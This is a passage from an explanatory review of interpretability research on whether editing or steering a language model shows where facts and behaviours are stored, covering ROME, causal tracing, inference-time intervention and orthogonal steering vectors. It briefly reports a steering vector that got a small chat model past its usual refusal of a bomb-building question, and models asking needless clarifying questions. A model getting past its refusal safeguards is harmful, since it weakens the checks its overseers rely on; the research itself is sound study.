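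In another experiment, they set the value vectors of 20 neurons to zero to erase a whole relation. When the relation was place of birth, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts the right words) rose by 106.6% for that relation and by only 1.1% for others. Although this changes weights, it has the same effect as silencing the neurons in every run, because a neuron with a value vector of zero writes nothing however active it is. The result shows that the model depends on these neurons for the relation, but it would also depend on them if they only relayed information from earlier layers.

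*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that also process images. It judges the chosen neurons by how well suppressing them removes the target knowledge and spares other knowledge. An earlier method spared other knowledge best but removed less of the target, so a method can look precise partly because it removes little. Both measures test only the effects of suppression, so they don't show whether the neurons store the knowledge or relay it.

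Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai's search to grammar. They used pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", which differ only in whether the determiner agrees with the noun. In BERT, the search found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities of singular and plural words but had only a limited effect on which word the model ranked first. They report the same limited effect for facts.

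They conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The grammatical result doesn't count against storage itself, because a model has to store grammar in its weights too. But it shows that the search finds whatever makes a word more likely in a given place. Finding a few neurons for "Dublin" is therefore no evidence that they hold a fact about Ireland rather than a pattern of wording.

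### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looked for facts in layers instead of single neurons. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenters add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one internal state to its value from the clean run, then let the model compute the rest as usual.

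If P is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P* in the corrupted run and P*(h) in the run with state h restored, then

total effect = P − P*, and indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring what MLP blocks wrote at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 points for what attention wrote there. Restoring states just before the answer also had large effects, as expected.

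A restored state includes the results of all earlier layers, so the peak in layer 15 could mark a point that only passes on information computed earlier. Meng and colleagues addressed this by restoring states while holding the MLP blocks at the same token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLP blocks in between must therefore add something necessary for the answer.

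They propose that these blocks recall properties of the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. The blocks may instead help to recognise the subject. The noise hides which building the prompt is about, so a block that combined "Space" and "Needle" into the name of one tower would also help to restore the answer, even if later weights supplied the link to Seattle.

### Writing a fact into a layer

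Meng and colleagues recognised that testing a claim about storage in weights requires intervening on the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes W, the second weight matrix of one MLP block, and treats it as a memory that maps each key vector k to a value vector Wk. Changing a fact about the Space Needle takes three steps.

The experimenters first find the key k* for the subject by averaging the block's neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. They then search for a vector v* that makes the model say "Paris" when they substitute it for the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, they change the weights:

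Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to disturb other associations as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the edited block produces v* whenever it receives the subject's key.

In a test with 10,000 questions, the model edited with ROME gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing. Ordinary training confined to one layer reached 99.6%. Meng and colleagues report that ROME is better at carrying the change over to new wordings without altering facts about other subjects. They take their results to confirm that the middle MLP layers have an important role in storing facts.

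We know that the layer stores the link between the Space Needle and Paris after the edit, because the experimenters put it in the layer's weights. The edit doesn't show whether the same layer used to store the link to Seattle. In the formula, Wk* is whatever the block wrote before the edit, and the edit replaces it with v* in every case. The procedure would have been exactly the same if Wk* had contained nothing about Seattle. The second step is itself an evocation, since it looks for a vector that makes the rest of the model output "Paris", and the third step makes that vector permanent.

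Edits of this kind often fail to change a model's answers to related questions. Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues, who changed a model's answer about where Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then place his university in Boston rather than Dublin. Editing methods succeeded about 90% of the time on simple rewordings, but only about 50% of the time on consequences like this one.

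Niu and colleagues added two tests. If an edit makes the model give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. And if an edit changes the model's answer about what a dentist does for a toothache, it should also change the answer for tooth pain. They report that the editing method ROME fails both tests, which they take as evidence that the edit alters word associations rather than knowledge.

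A less sweeping explanation is that a model may store "Canada, capital, Ottawa" and "Ottawa, capital of, Canada" as two associations with different keys. Changing one would then leave the other in place, but both would still be stored information. Under either explanation, the edited weights were not the only source of what the model could output about the fact.

### Tracing and editing compared

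If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best in the layers that tracing picks out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, completed correctly. Tracing picked out different layers for different facts, and many of these facts were traced to layers outside the range that ROME-style methods normally edit.

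For each fact they traced the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and expressed the effect as a share of the lost probability. They then used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one, separately at each of nine layers. They measured success as

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

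At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with a stronger trace at that layer were thus very slightly harder to overwrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated R², the share of the variation in rewrite scores that a predictor accounts for:

| Predictor of the rewrite score | R² |
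|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

The first figure is probably high mainly because edits at the last layer fail, which makes the layer a good predictor of success. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. These high scores also suggest an objection to the correlation, because there is little variation in success for tracing to predict when almost every edit succeeds.

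Hase and colleagues answer much of this objection with their other measures. When they scored the edits on new wordings of the prompt, the choice of layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing effect raised the figure only to 30.3%. The link between tracing and editing success was similarly weak with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. The result also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, so it doesn't depend on facts being spread across every layer. All of these tests used short English prompts and models that are small by today's standards.

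The team then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In one variant, they tried to erase the true answer by making it as improbable as possible. If tracing found where the fact is stored, it should be most useful here, but it added at most 0.3 percentage points to the variation explained by the choice of layer.

Only a variant called Fact Forcing showed a clear link. In this task, the experimenters add the same kind of noise to the subject as in tracing, then change the weights so that the model gives the correct answer despite the noise. When they did this by ordinary training over five layers, adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666. This increase was statistically significant but small, and with ROME it was only 0.003.

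The two measures agree in this case because they test almost the same thing. Tracing inserts the correct state into a damaged run to see whether the answer returns, and Fact Forcing trains a layer to produce a useful state in the same damaged run. If one method can restore the answer at a layer, the other is somewhat more likely to work there too. Neither requires the layer's weights to have held the fact beforehand.

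### Why an overwritten fact may have been elsewhere

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so one layer can outweigh what another has written. Take a prompt that GPT-J completes with "Spain", as in one of Hase and colleagues' examples about a university in Madrid, and suppose that an experimenter wants "Sweden". In a simplified model with invented numbers, the difference between the two words' scores is a sum over layers:

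D = score(Spain) − score(Sweden) = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₈

Suppose layer 8 stores the fact and contributes 3 to D, and the other layers contribute 1 in total. D is then 4, and the model outputs "Spain". If the experimenter edits layer 20 so that its contribution falls by 6, D becomes −2 and the model outputs "Sweden". The edit doesn't change the weights of layer 8, and undoing it would make the model output "Spain" again.

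An edit to an earlier layer may instead change the vector that layer 8 receives, so that it no longer matches the key for this university and layer 8 writes something else. The model then gives the new answer, although layer 8's weights still hold the old association. This resembles the case of the amnesic mice, in which the cue no longer evoked fear but activating the tagged cells with light still did.

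Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, citing a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that the order of layers can change with little effect on behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite the same work for the opposite point, that swapping layers arbitrarily greatly damages a model. If layers are not interchangeable, it is surprising that edits work in so many of them, and Hase and colleagues do not resolve this.

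How much a successful edit says about storage depends on how often edits succeed in the wrong place:

strength of the evidence = P(success | the layer stored the fact) / P(success | it did not)

Average rewrite scores were above 96% at eight of the nine layers tested, so this ratio must be close to 1 unless nearly all of those layers stored the fact. If it is close to 1, a successful edit hardly changes the odds that the edited layer stores the fact. The result needs to be compared with results from places where nobody expected to find the fact, such as other layers or, in work on truthfulness, randomly chosen attention heads.

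The lack of correlation does not show which method fails to find where a fact is stored, and perhaps neither finds it. Hase and colleagues often write as if tracing showed where facts are stored, but in their discussion they describe it more carefully, as showing where the model carries factual information during a run. Editing shows where changing the weights can alter the output. To check either method, researchers would need to know beforehand where the information was stored, as they do when they plant strings in chosen weights.

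### Localised edits in five model families

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, made a similar comparison for a decision instead of a fact. They gave language models simple tasks with three items to choose from, and the model had to either act on an item or ask one question. Many models asked even when only one item fitted the request. Five of the 13 model families were suitable for the study because they sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted directly.

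The researchers trained a classifier to predict, from the activations at the prompt's last token, whether the model was about to ask a question. This gave them a direction at each layer, and they set the activation's position along it to a value more typical of acting. At the best layer, a strong version of this intervention turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. Random directions at the same layers turned no questions into actions, but the researchers tested those only with a milder version, so they should be compared with the milder results in the table below.

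The researchers next tried to write the correction into the weights with LoRA. Using the same training data, they trained one version that changed only a band of layers around where steering had worked and another that changed all layers. To pass, an edited model had to need no more than half as many corrections as before, keep asking when the request really was ambiguous, and lose little general ability. They repeated the procedure three times for every model except gemma.

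| Model | Strong steering | Milder steering | Band edit passed | All-layer edit passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 20% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 83% | 12% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 20% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 16% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 75% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Steering changed the decision in all five families, but the band edit was reliable only in Qwen. In gemma it produced a model that never asked questions, and in OLMo it removed too many useful ones. Zavattari and colleagues had written down a rule to predict where a band edit would work, based on how much the direction for asking overlaps with one for style. When that rule failed on OLMo, they added a second, based on the depth of the best layer. The results on Phi-4 contradicted both rules.

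These failures are weak evidence about where the models store the tendency to ask. In gemma, an edit succeeded once the band covered 18 of the 26 layers, while narrower bands either failed to learn the correction or learned only "never ask". So a narrow band may be unable to learn a rule with an exception, regardless of what its layers stored before. The success in Qwen is also weak evidence, because training wrote a new policy into those layers, and they could have learned it without having stored the old one.

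## Attention heads edited to make a model truthful

Researchers have compared editing chosen attention heads with editing random ones, using a method that makes language models more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues developed the method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) after studying the language model LLaMA-7B. They found that a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones, with accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's written answers. They wanted those answers to reflect the information already in the activations.

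### Inference-time intervention

The questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each has several true and several false answers, which makes 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer. Li and colleagues gave the model each pair and saved the output of every attention head at the last token. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total, and the output o_h of head h is a list of 128 numbers. For each head they trained a probe, a classifier that uses only these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is true:

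p(true) = sigmoid(w_h · o_h)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On pairs held back from training, the probes for many heads did no better than chance, while the best, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. A single probe that read all the heads reached 84.4%, so this kind of probe could extract nearly as much from one head as from all of them.

The method then keeps the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each of them, it takes the difference of means, true answers minus false ones, scaled to length 1. Call this θ_h, and let σ_h be the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. While the model writes its answer, the intervention changes what the heads add to the residual stream r at every new token:

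r′ = r + Σ_h W_h (o_h + α σ_h θ_h)

W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream, and θ_h is zero for every head outside the chosen set. The number α sets the strength of the edit. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and α = 15, which moves each chosen head's output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

A model that always replies "I have no comment" never says anything false, so they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised this combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also tried other directions and other sets of heads on LLaMA-7B itself, choosing the best strength for each:

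| Edit to LLaMA-7B | Combined score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random directions at the chosen heads | 31.2% |
| The probes' own directions at the chosen heads | 34.8% |
| Mean differences at the chosen heads | 42.3% |
| Mean differences at all heads | 35.4% |

Editing a few heads worked better than editing every head, which makes those few look special. Li and colleagues do not claim to understand mechanistically what the intervention does inside the model. But they write that a subset of heads seems to play an outsized role in how the model processes truthfulness, and readers could easily infer from this that truthfulness is located in those heads.

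### Chosen heads and random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025) tested that idea on Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a blog-track post at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They selected heads with probes in the same way, but kept 16 instead of 48. They then drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed mean-difference vectors for those heads in the same way, and tried a range of strengths for each set.

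The chosen heads had higher combined scores than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Hase and colleagues had warned that a successful edit does not by itself show that the edited place is the best one available. This comparison seems to supply that further evidence.

### The best edit at each place

However, a mean difference is only one of many vectors that someone could add at a head. Let S(H, e) be the score that the model reaches after edit e at a set of heads H. The comparison above used whatever edit the recipe produced for each set. Wang and Veitch argue that a claim about the place itself should rest on the best edit possible there:

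S*(H) = max over e of S(H, e)

They searched for this edit by training. From 60% of the questions they made 6,560 preference pairs, each consisting of a question x, a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻. If π₀ gives the original model's probabilities and π the edited model's, training minimises the sum over all pairs of

[ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

The first two terms measure how much the true answer has gained on the false one. The setting τ determines the target gain, and the square penalises both falling short of it and exceeding it, so training is less likely to disturb the rest of the model's behaviour.

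The edit itself is a change to a layer's output matrix W, which contains the matrices W_h of its 32 heads side by side. Let o be the outputs of all 32 heads joined into one list of 4,096 numbers. Training finds two lists of the same length, a and b, and changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (Wb)aᵀ

This is a rank-one update, because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. Its effect on the residual stream is

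r′ = r_original + (a · o) Σ_h W_h b_h

The part b_h corresponds to the vector that inference-time intervention adds at head h, and a · o sets the strength, which can now vary with the text. Wang and Veitch limit the edit to certain heads by forcing b_h to be zero for all the others.

As a benchmark, they trained such updates on all the heads. They call this fine-tuning the full model, although it changes only the attention output matrices. The resulting model was close to perfect at combining truthfulness with informativeness, and far better than the model edited with mean-difference vectors. Since a better edit to all the heads works very well, the poor result from editing every head in the table above came from the vectors.

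Trained edits at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as this benchmark. Trained edits at 16 random heads often did too, even though the same random sets had mostly failed in the first comparison.

With sixteen heads to edit, training might have enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour. Wang and Veitch therefore picked 24 heads at random and trained an edit at each one separately. The edits at five of these heads matched the benchmark, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. If the 24 heads are typical, editing any one of about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would be enough. The true number could be higher, because training may have missed edits that would work at the other heads.

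Conversely, probes can be accurate at heads that give little control. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes tests of the same method in which hundreds of heads tied for the highest probe accuracy, far more than the 48 that the method edits. The tie-breaking rule therefore determined which heads were treated as the behaviour's location.

### Why the first comparison misled

The method computes the vectors from the same activations that the probes use to select the heads. If a probe cannot separate true from false answers at some head, the average activations for the two kinds of answer are probably close together, and the direction from one average to the other may be mostly noise. The method still scales this direction to length 1 and shifts the head's output along it.

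In a space of 128 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by about

1/√128 ≈ 0.09

Even if one direction at a random head would make the model more truthful, a push along a noisy vector would go only about 9% of its length in that direction, so the head would seem to have no influence. The chosen heads also had little effect when pushed along random directions, which raised LLaMA-7B's score only from 30.5% to 31.2%. The small p-value shows a real difference between the two groups, but the groups differed in the quality of their vectors as well as in their heads.

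Researchers still use comparisons with random heads to validate methods of selecting heads. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) does so for a method that edits heads thought to be responsible for harmful output. On questions in widely used languages, editing random heads lowered the harmfulness score of a Llama model from 0.42 to 0.32 and that of a Qwen model from 0.24 to 0.21. Editing the selected heads lowered the scores much more. Unless the random heads also received the best edit available to them, this difference could again be due to the edits rather than to which heads were edited.

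### What the trained edit reads and adds

Wang and Veitch restrict b, which determines where the edit writes, to the chosen heads, but let a read from the whole layer. An edit at a single head therefore has 4,096 trained numbers for reading and only 128 for writing. The head supplies one thirty-second of what the edit can read, and otherwise determines only the layer and the directions in which the edit can write. An edit at a random head could thus succeed by reading from other heads in the layer that carry more relevant information. This makes the single-head result less surprising, but the original inference still fails, because edits at the chosen heads could also read from the whole layer and did no better.

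Training may also add a behaviour to the model instead of finding one already there, as with the editing of facts. The 6,560 pairs contain a lot of information about which answers count as true. Wang and Veitch trained and tested only on questions from TruthfulQA, which consists of misconceptions, so a general tendency to doubt popular claims might be enough to raise the score. A single direction can carry such a tendency to the later layers. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined small trained updates to one component of a model and compared the vectors they added on training examples and on a description of the battle of Trafalgar. The vectors almost always lay along the same line, so the updates had mostly learned to steer. In Wang and Veitch's edit, the vectors added at each layer must lie along one line, because the update can write only along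 Wb.

Wang and Veitch's main point is that if the edit adds the behaviour, success at a chosen head is no better evidence of earlier storage there than success at a random head. The objection counts against their stronger claim that localisation fails in this example. They see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localised at a place that is only as good as a random one. Yet, as with facts, many heads could store the same information, or edits elsewhere could override what the chosen heads store. In an experiment with deliberately injected information, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) found that knowing where the information was did not predict the better place to intervene. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) likewise challenge the assumption that confining changes to particular weights is a sign of effective removal. Equal success elsewhere therefore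 removes the reason for thinking the chosen heads special, but it is only weak evidence that they store nothing relevant.

### Trained offsets in three other models

Wang and Veitch studied one model and one concept. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) ran a close independent test slightly earlier in *LoFiT*, a paper that argues for choosing heads carefully. They trained a constant vector for each edited head, using preference pairs for TruthfulQA as Wang and Veitch did. This vector takes no input from the other heads, so it avoids the problem with *a*. They edited 3% of the heads in each of three models and compared several ways of choosing them. They measured multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than any false answer.

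| Edit | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 28.4% | 29.1% |
| Mean differences at probe-chosen heads | 29.7% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Trained offsets at random heads | 55.2% | 46.6% | 54.3% |
| Trained offsets at probe-chosen heads | 56.7% | 57.1% | 56.5% |
| Trained offsets at heads chosen by a trial round of training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 56.7% |

Replacing mean differences with trained offsets at the probe-chosen heads raised accuracy by 24 to 27 points. Using trained offsets at probe-chosen heads instead of random ones added only 1.5 points in Gemma and 2.2 in the larger Llama, but 10.5 in the smaller Llama. Trained offsets at random heads produced 94%, 92% and 63%, respectively, of the improvement they produced at probe-chosen heads. In all three models, how the heads were edited mattered more than which heads were edited, and this result does not depend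 on letting the edit read from a whole layer.

Yin and colleagues emphasise the advantage of selecting heads, and selection does help on this benchmark. On puzzles about family relationships, however, random heads beat probe-chosen ones by 1.2 to 3.1 points in all three models. On questions that require reasoning from an altered fact, the probe-chosen heads were ahead by 1.9 to 7.5 points. Yin and colleagues also tested heads selected for one task on another. In Llama 2-13B, heads selected for a different task could do worse on TruthfulQA than random heads, so the choice of heads matters even when the edits are trained.

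If poor vectors explain much of the apparent difference between heads, choosing better heads should help untrained vectors more than trained ones. *REAL* (2025), which proposes another way to rank heads, reports results that fit this prediction. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the new ranking raised the truthfulness of written answers from 54.6% to 77.6% with untrained vectors (mean differences), and from 67.7% to 75.2% with preference-trained vectors. The trained vectors started higher and had less room to improve, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The paper also reports that the original method fails on Qwen and Llama-3.1 models, probably because the heads in these models share some of their parts.

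Evidence from tasks other than truthfulness is more limited. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered heads to improve a model's reasoning and found no consistent advantage for selected heads over random ones on 512 test problems. But steering had no consistent benefit in that test, so there was little effect that choosing better heads could have increased.

### Where the choice of place still mattered

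Even with trained edits, the chosen heads in Alpaca kept a small advantage over random heads on multiple-choice accuracy. Wang and Veitch point out that this measure only compares fixed answers. A model can assign a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one, yet give both such low probabilities that it writes something else. They suggest that the chosen heads might have a special role in what the model "knows", though not in what it writes, but caution that their results are not rigorous evidence for this. The probes had selected the heads using fixed answers of the same kind, so an advantage on this measure is unsurprising. Yin and colleagues compared random and chosen heads only by multiple choice on TruthfulQA, which may have made the choice of heads look more important than it is for written answers.

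The size of an edit can also affect how much its location matters. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compared training selected weights with training random ones in a model with three billion weights. Selected weights did three to four percentage points better when 10,000 were trained, but the difference largely disappeared at 100,000. A larger edit may therefore make up for a poor location. To detect a privileged head, it would make sense to test the smallest edit that still works, such as a constant offset at one head, alongside the best possible edit.

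A single score can also hide differences between layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained small additions to the weights in the early, middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or in all of them. They measured whether the model learned the new material, applied it in new contexts, and refrained from applying it where it didn't belong. When the material was an invented word for a familiar concept, training the early layers taught the word almost as well as training all layers (97.2% against 99.7%) and prevented misuse much better (68.0% against 39.7%), but it was 44.3 points worse at transfer to new contexts. New facts were easier to teach in late layers than in early ones. Most of the predicted differences recurred across five model families.

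These experiments compared blocks of layers, which differ more than single heads do, and they studied new learning rather than earlier storage. But they show how edits in two places could score equally on TruthfulQA and still differ on other kinds of questions. Li and colleagues' intervention also helped on questions from outside TruthfulQA, raising LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on real search queries and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia. Running the same test on edits trained at chosen and random heads would show whether the random heads still match the chosen ones outside the benchmark used for training.

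## Hundreds of directions that evoke the same behaviour

If trained edits at random attention heads can work as well as edits at chosen ones, the same may be true of directions. In the summer of 2024, a participant in MATS, a research training programme, found more than 800 vectors that make a small language model write code, each at right angles to all the others. Yet researchers often name a steering vector after the behaviour it evokes, as in "the refusal direction", which suggests that the model has one direction for that behaviour and that they have found it.

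### The search for orthogonal vectors

Vectors at right angles are called orthogonal. The cosine measures how closely two vectors agree in direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, also called its norm. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors in it can be mutually orthogonal. The starting vector came from MELBO, Mack and Turner's method for finding hidden behaviours without specifying them beforehand. MELBO searches for a vector of fixed norm whose addition at layer 8 changes the activations at layer 16 as much as possible. One such vector made the model answer in Python. The model normally refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but when asked with this vector added, it wrote a harmless definition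 of a program object called "Bomb".

The researcher then searched for other vectors with the same effect. Let f(v) be the layer 16 activations, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, with v added at layer 8. If v₀ is the original vector, the search adjusts a new vector θ in small steps to reduce the distance

‖f(θ) − f(v₀)‖

After each step, the program removes any part of θ that lies along v₀ or along a vector it has already found.

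The search produced 1,558 vectors before their norms shrank to zero. Most of the first 800-odd evoked code, usually Python but occasionally another language such as JavaScript. After about the 1,030th, most no longer evoked code, and after about the 1,300th, the model mostly refused. The researcher judged these effects mainly by reading answers to the question about the bomb, but the code vectors also worked on other prompts. Up to about the 700th vector, the model's next-token predictions differed little from those under the original vector.

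The original vector had a norm of 7, while the code vectors found later had norms of about 20. When the researcher scaled some of these down to 7, the model refused as usual. The original vector is therefore unusual in evoking code at such a small norm. But the search for the others did not penalize large norms, so it might have missed smaller vectors that also work.

### Three explanations

The model might represent code redundantly. When a network has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. The network could have several directions for a common concept and use whichever interferes least with the rest of the text. The researcher suggested this but doubted that a model would need 800 directions for one concept.

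The vectors might instead produce code as an artefact, by pushing the network into states that never occur in normal operation. Their large norms support this explanation. The researcher thought that their success on other prompts counted against it, but an artefact could also work on many prompts. A more informative test would be to have the model write code many times without steering and measure how far its activations lie along each of the 800 vectors. If the activations never move along a vector, the model is unlikely to use that vector to represent code.

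Readers of the results proposed a third explanation, that later layers respond to a single direction d and every code vector has a large enough component along d to evoke the behaviour. Orthogonal vectors can share this component because their remaining components can cancel its contribution to their dot products.

### How many orthogonal vectors can share one direction

The following calculation is a constructed one and was not part of the experiment. Suppose that d has length 1 and that a vector θ evokes code whenever its component along d is at least c:

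θ · d ≥ c

Suppose also that n orthogonal vectors of norm R all meet this condition. Dividing each by R gives vectors u₁ to uₙ of length 1. By Bessel's inequality, a generalisation of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of d along these vectors cannot add up to more than its squared length:

(u₁ · d)² + (u₂ · d)² + … + (uₙ · d)² ≤ 1

Each term is at least (c/R)², so n(c/R)² ≤ 1, or

n ≤ R²/c²

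For n = 800, c/R can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, so each vector needs only that cosine with d, an angle of about 88 degrees. At a norm of 20, this gives a component of about 0.7 along d. Scaling the vector down to a norm of 7 reduces the component to 0.25, which would explain why the shortened vectors failed. The original vector, also with a norm of 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to reach 0.7. The inequality also explains why the code vectors run out, because each one uses up part of d's squared length.

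This explanation predicts that roughly 5% of random vectors with a norm of 20 should evoke code. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and d has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022, so a cosine of 0.035 is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Since 0.035 is the highest threshold the inequality allows, the true share could be larger but not much smaller. If someone tried 100 random vectors and none evoked code, that would be strong evidence against the explanation, which gives that outcome a probability of only about 0.4%.

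One reader compared code vectors with random ones on the same model, using a question about feeding a cat. The code vectors led to very similar activations at layer 16, but the random vectors did not. The reader did not count how many random vectors evoked code.

### Averages of the code vectors

The researcher also tried averaging the vectors. The average of the first two sometimes evoked code and sometimes a refusal, and the average of the first 20 evoked only a refusal. This seemed to show that the vectors do not combine. But another reader pointed out that averaging orthogonal vectors shortens them. If each has norm R, then

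‖(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ)/n‖ = R/√n

The average of 20 vectors of norm 20 has a norm of about 4.5, and even single vectors had failed to evoke code at a norm of 7. When the researcher multiplied each average of n vectors by √n to restore its norm, the averages evoked code again.

The failure of the plain averages is evidence against a single direction. If each vector has a component of at least c along d, so does their average, however many vectors go into it, because averaging cancels only what the vectors do not share. If only this component mattered, the plain average of 20 vectors would have worked without rescaling.

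A modified version of the explanation fits both results. Suppose that later layers respond to many directions, which together span a space of k dimensions, and that a vector works if the part of it inside this space has a length of at least c. Applying Bessel's inequality to k orthogonal directions in the space gives

n ≤ kR²/c²

Different vectors can now evoke code through different directions. If their parts inside the space are orthogonal, the average of these parts is also shorter, and multiplying it by √n restores the length.

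This version also predicts a different result for random vectors. If k were 100 (an invented number), 800 orthogonal vectors could each have 35% of their length inside the space, since √(100/800) ≈ 0.35. A random vector would have about 22%, with little variation. If a vector needed close to 35% to work, almost no random vector would evoke code. If random vectors always failed in an experiment, that would count against one shared direction but would be compatible with a large set of shared directions. Such a set would be a form of redundancy, though the model might use only a few of its directions when it writes code without steering.

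Whichever of these explanations is right, evoking code does not make a vector the model's direction for code, because hundreds of other vectors evoke it too. The same weights turned the altered activations into Python in every case.

### A proof that steering vectors are not unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that a model's behaviour cannot identify a single correct steering vector. Their proof concerns small changes. Let o(h) be the list of scores for the next token when a layer's activations are h. Adding αv then gives approximately

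o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each score changes when each activation changes slightly. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The vectors with Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

The algebra is correct, but J depends on the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they produce the same output on every prompt and at every strength. A single v₀ would therefore have to lie in the null space for all prompts at once, and the proof does not show that such a vector exists. J also need not have an exact null space, because a language model has more possible tokens than activations in a layer. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that J has a low effective rank,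 meaning that many directions have very little effect on the output, but this makes vectors nearly equivalent at best.

The proof would also be compatible with a privileged direction. The vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect because they share a part outside the null space. Two research teams could therefore extract different vectors even if the model responds only to the part they share. The proof also cannot explain the code vectors. In a linear approximation, the average of vectors with equal effects has the same effect, but the plain averages failed.

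### Were the added vectors large enough?

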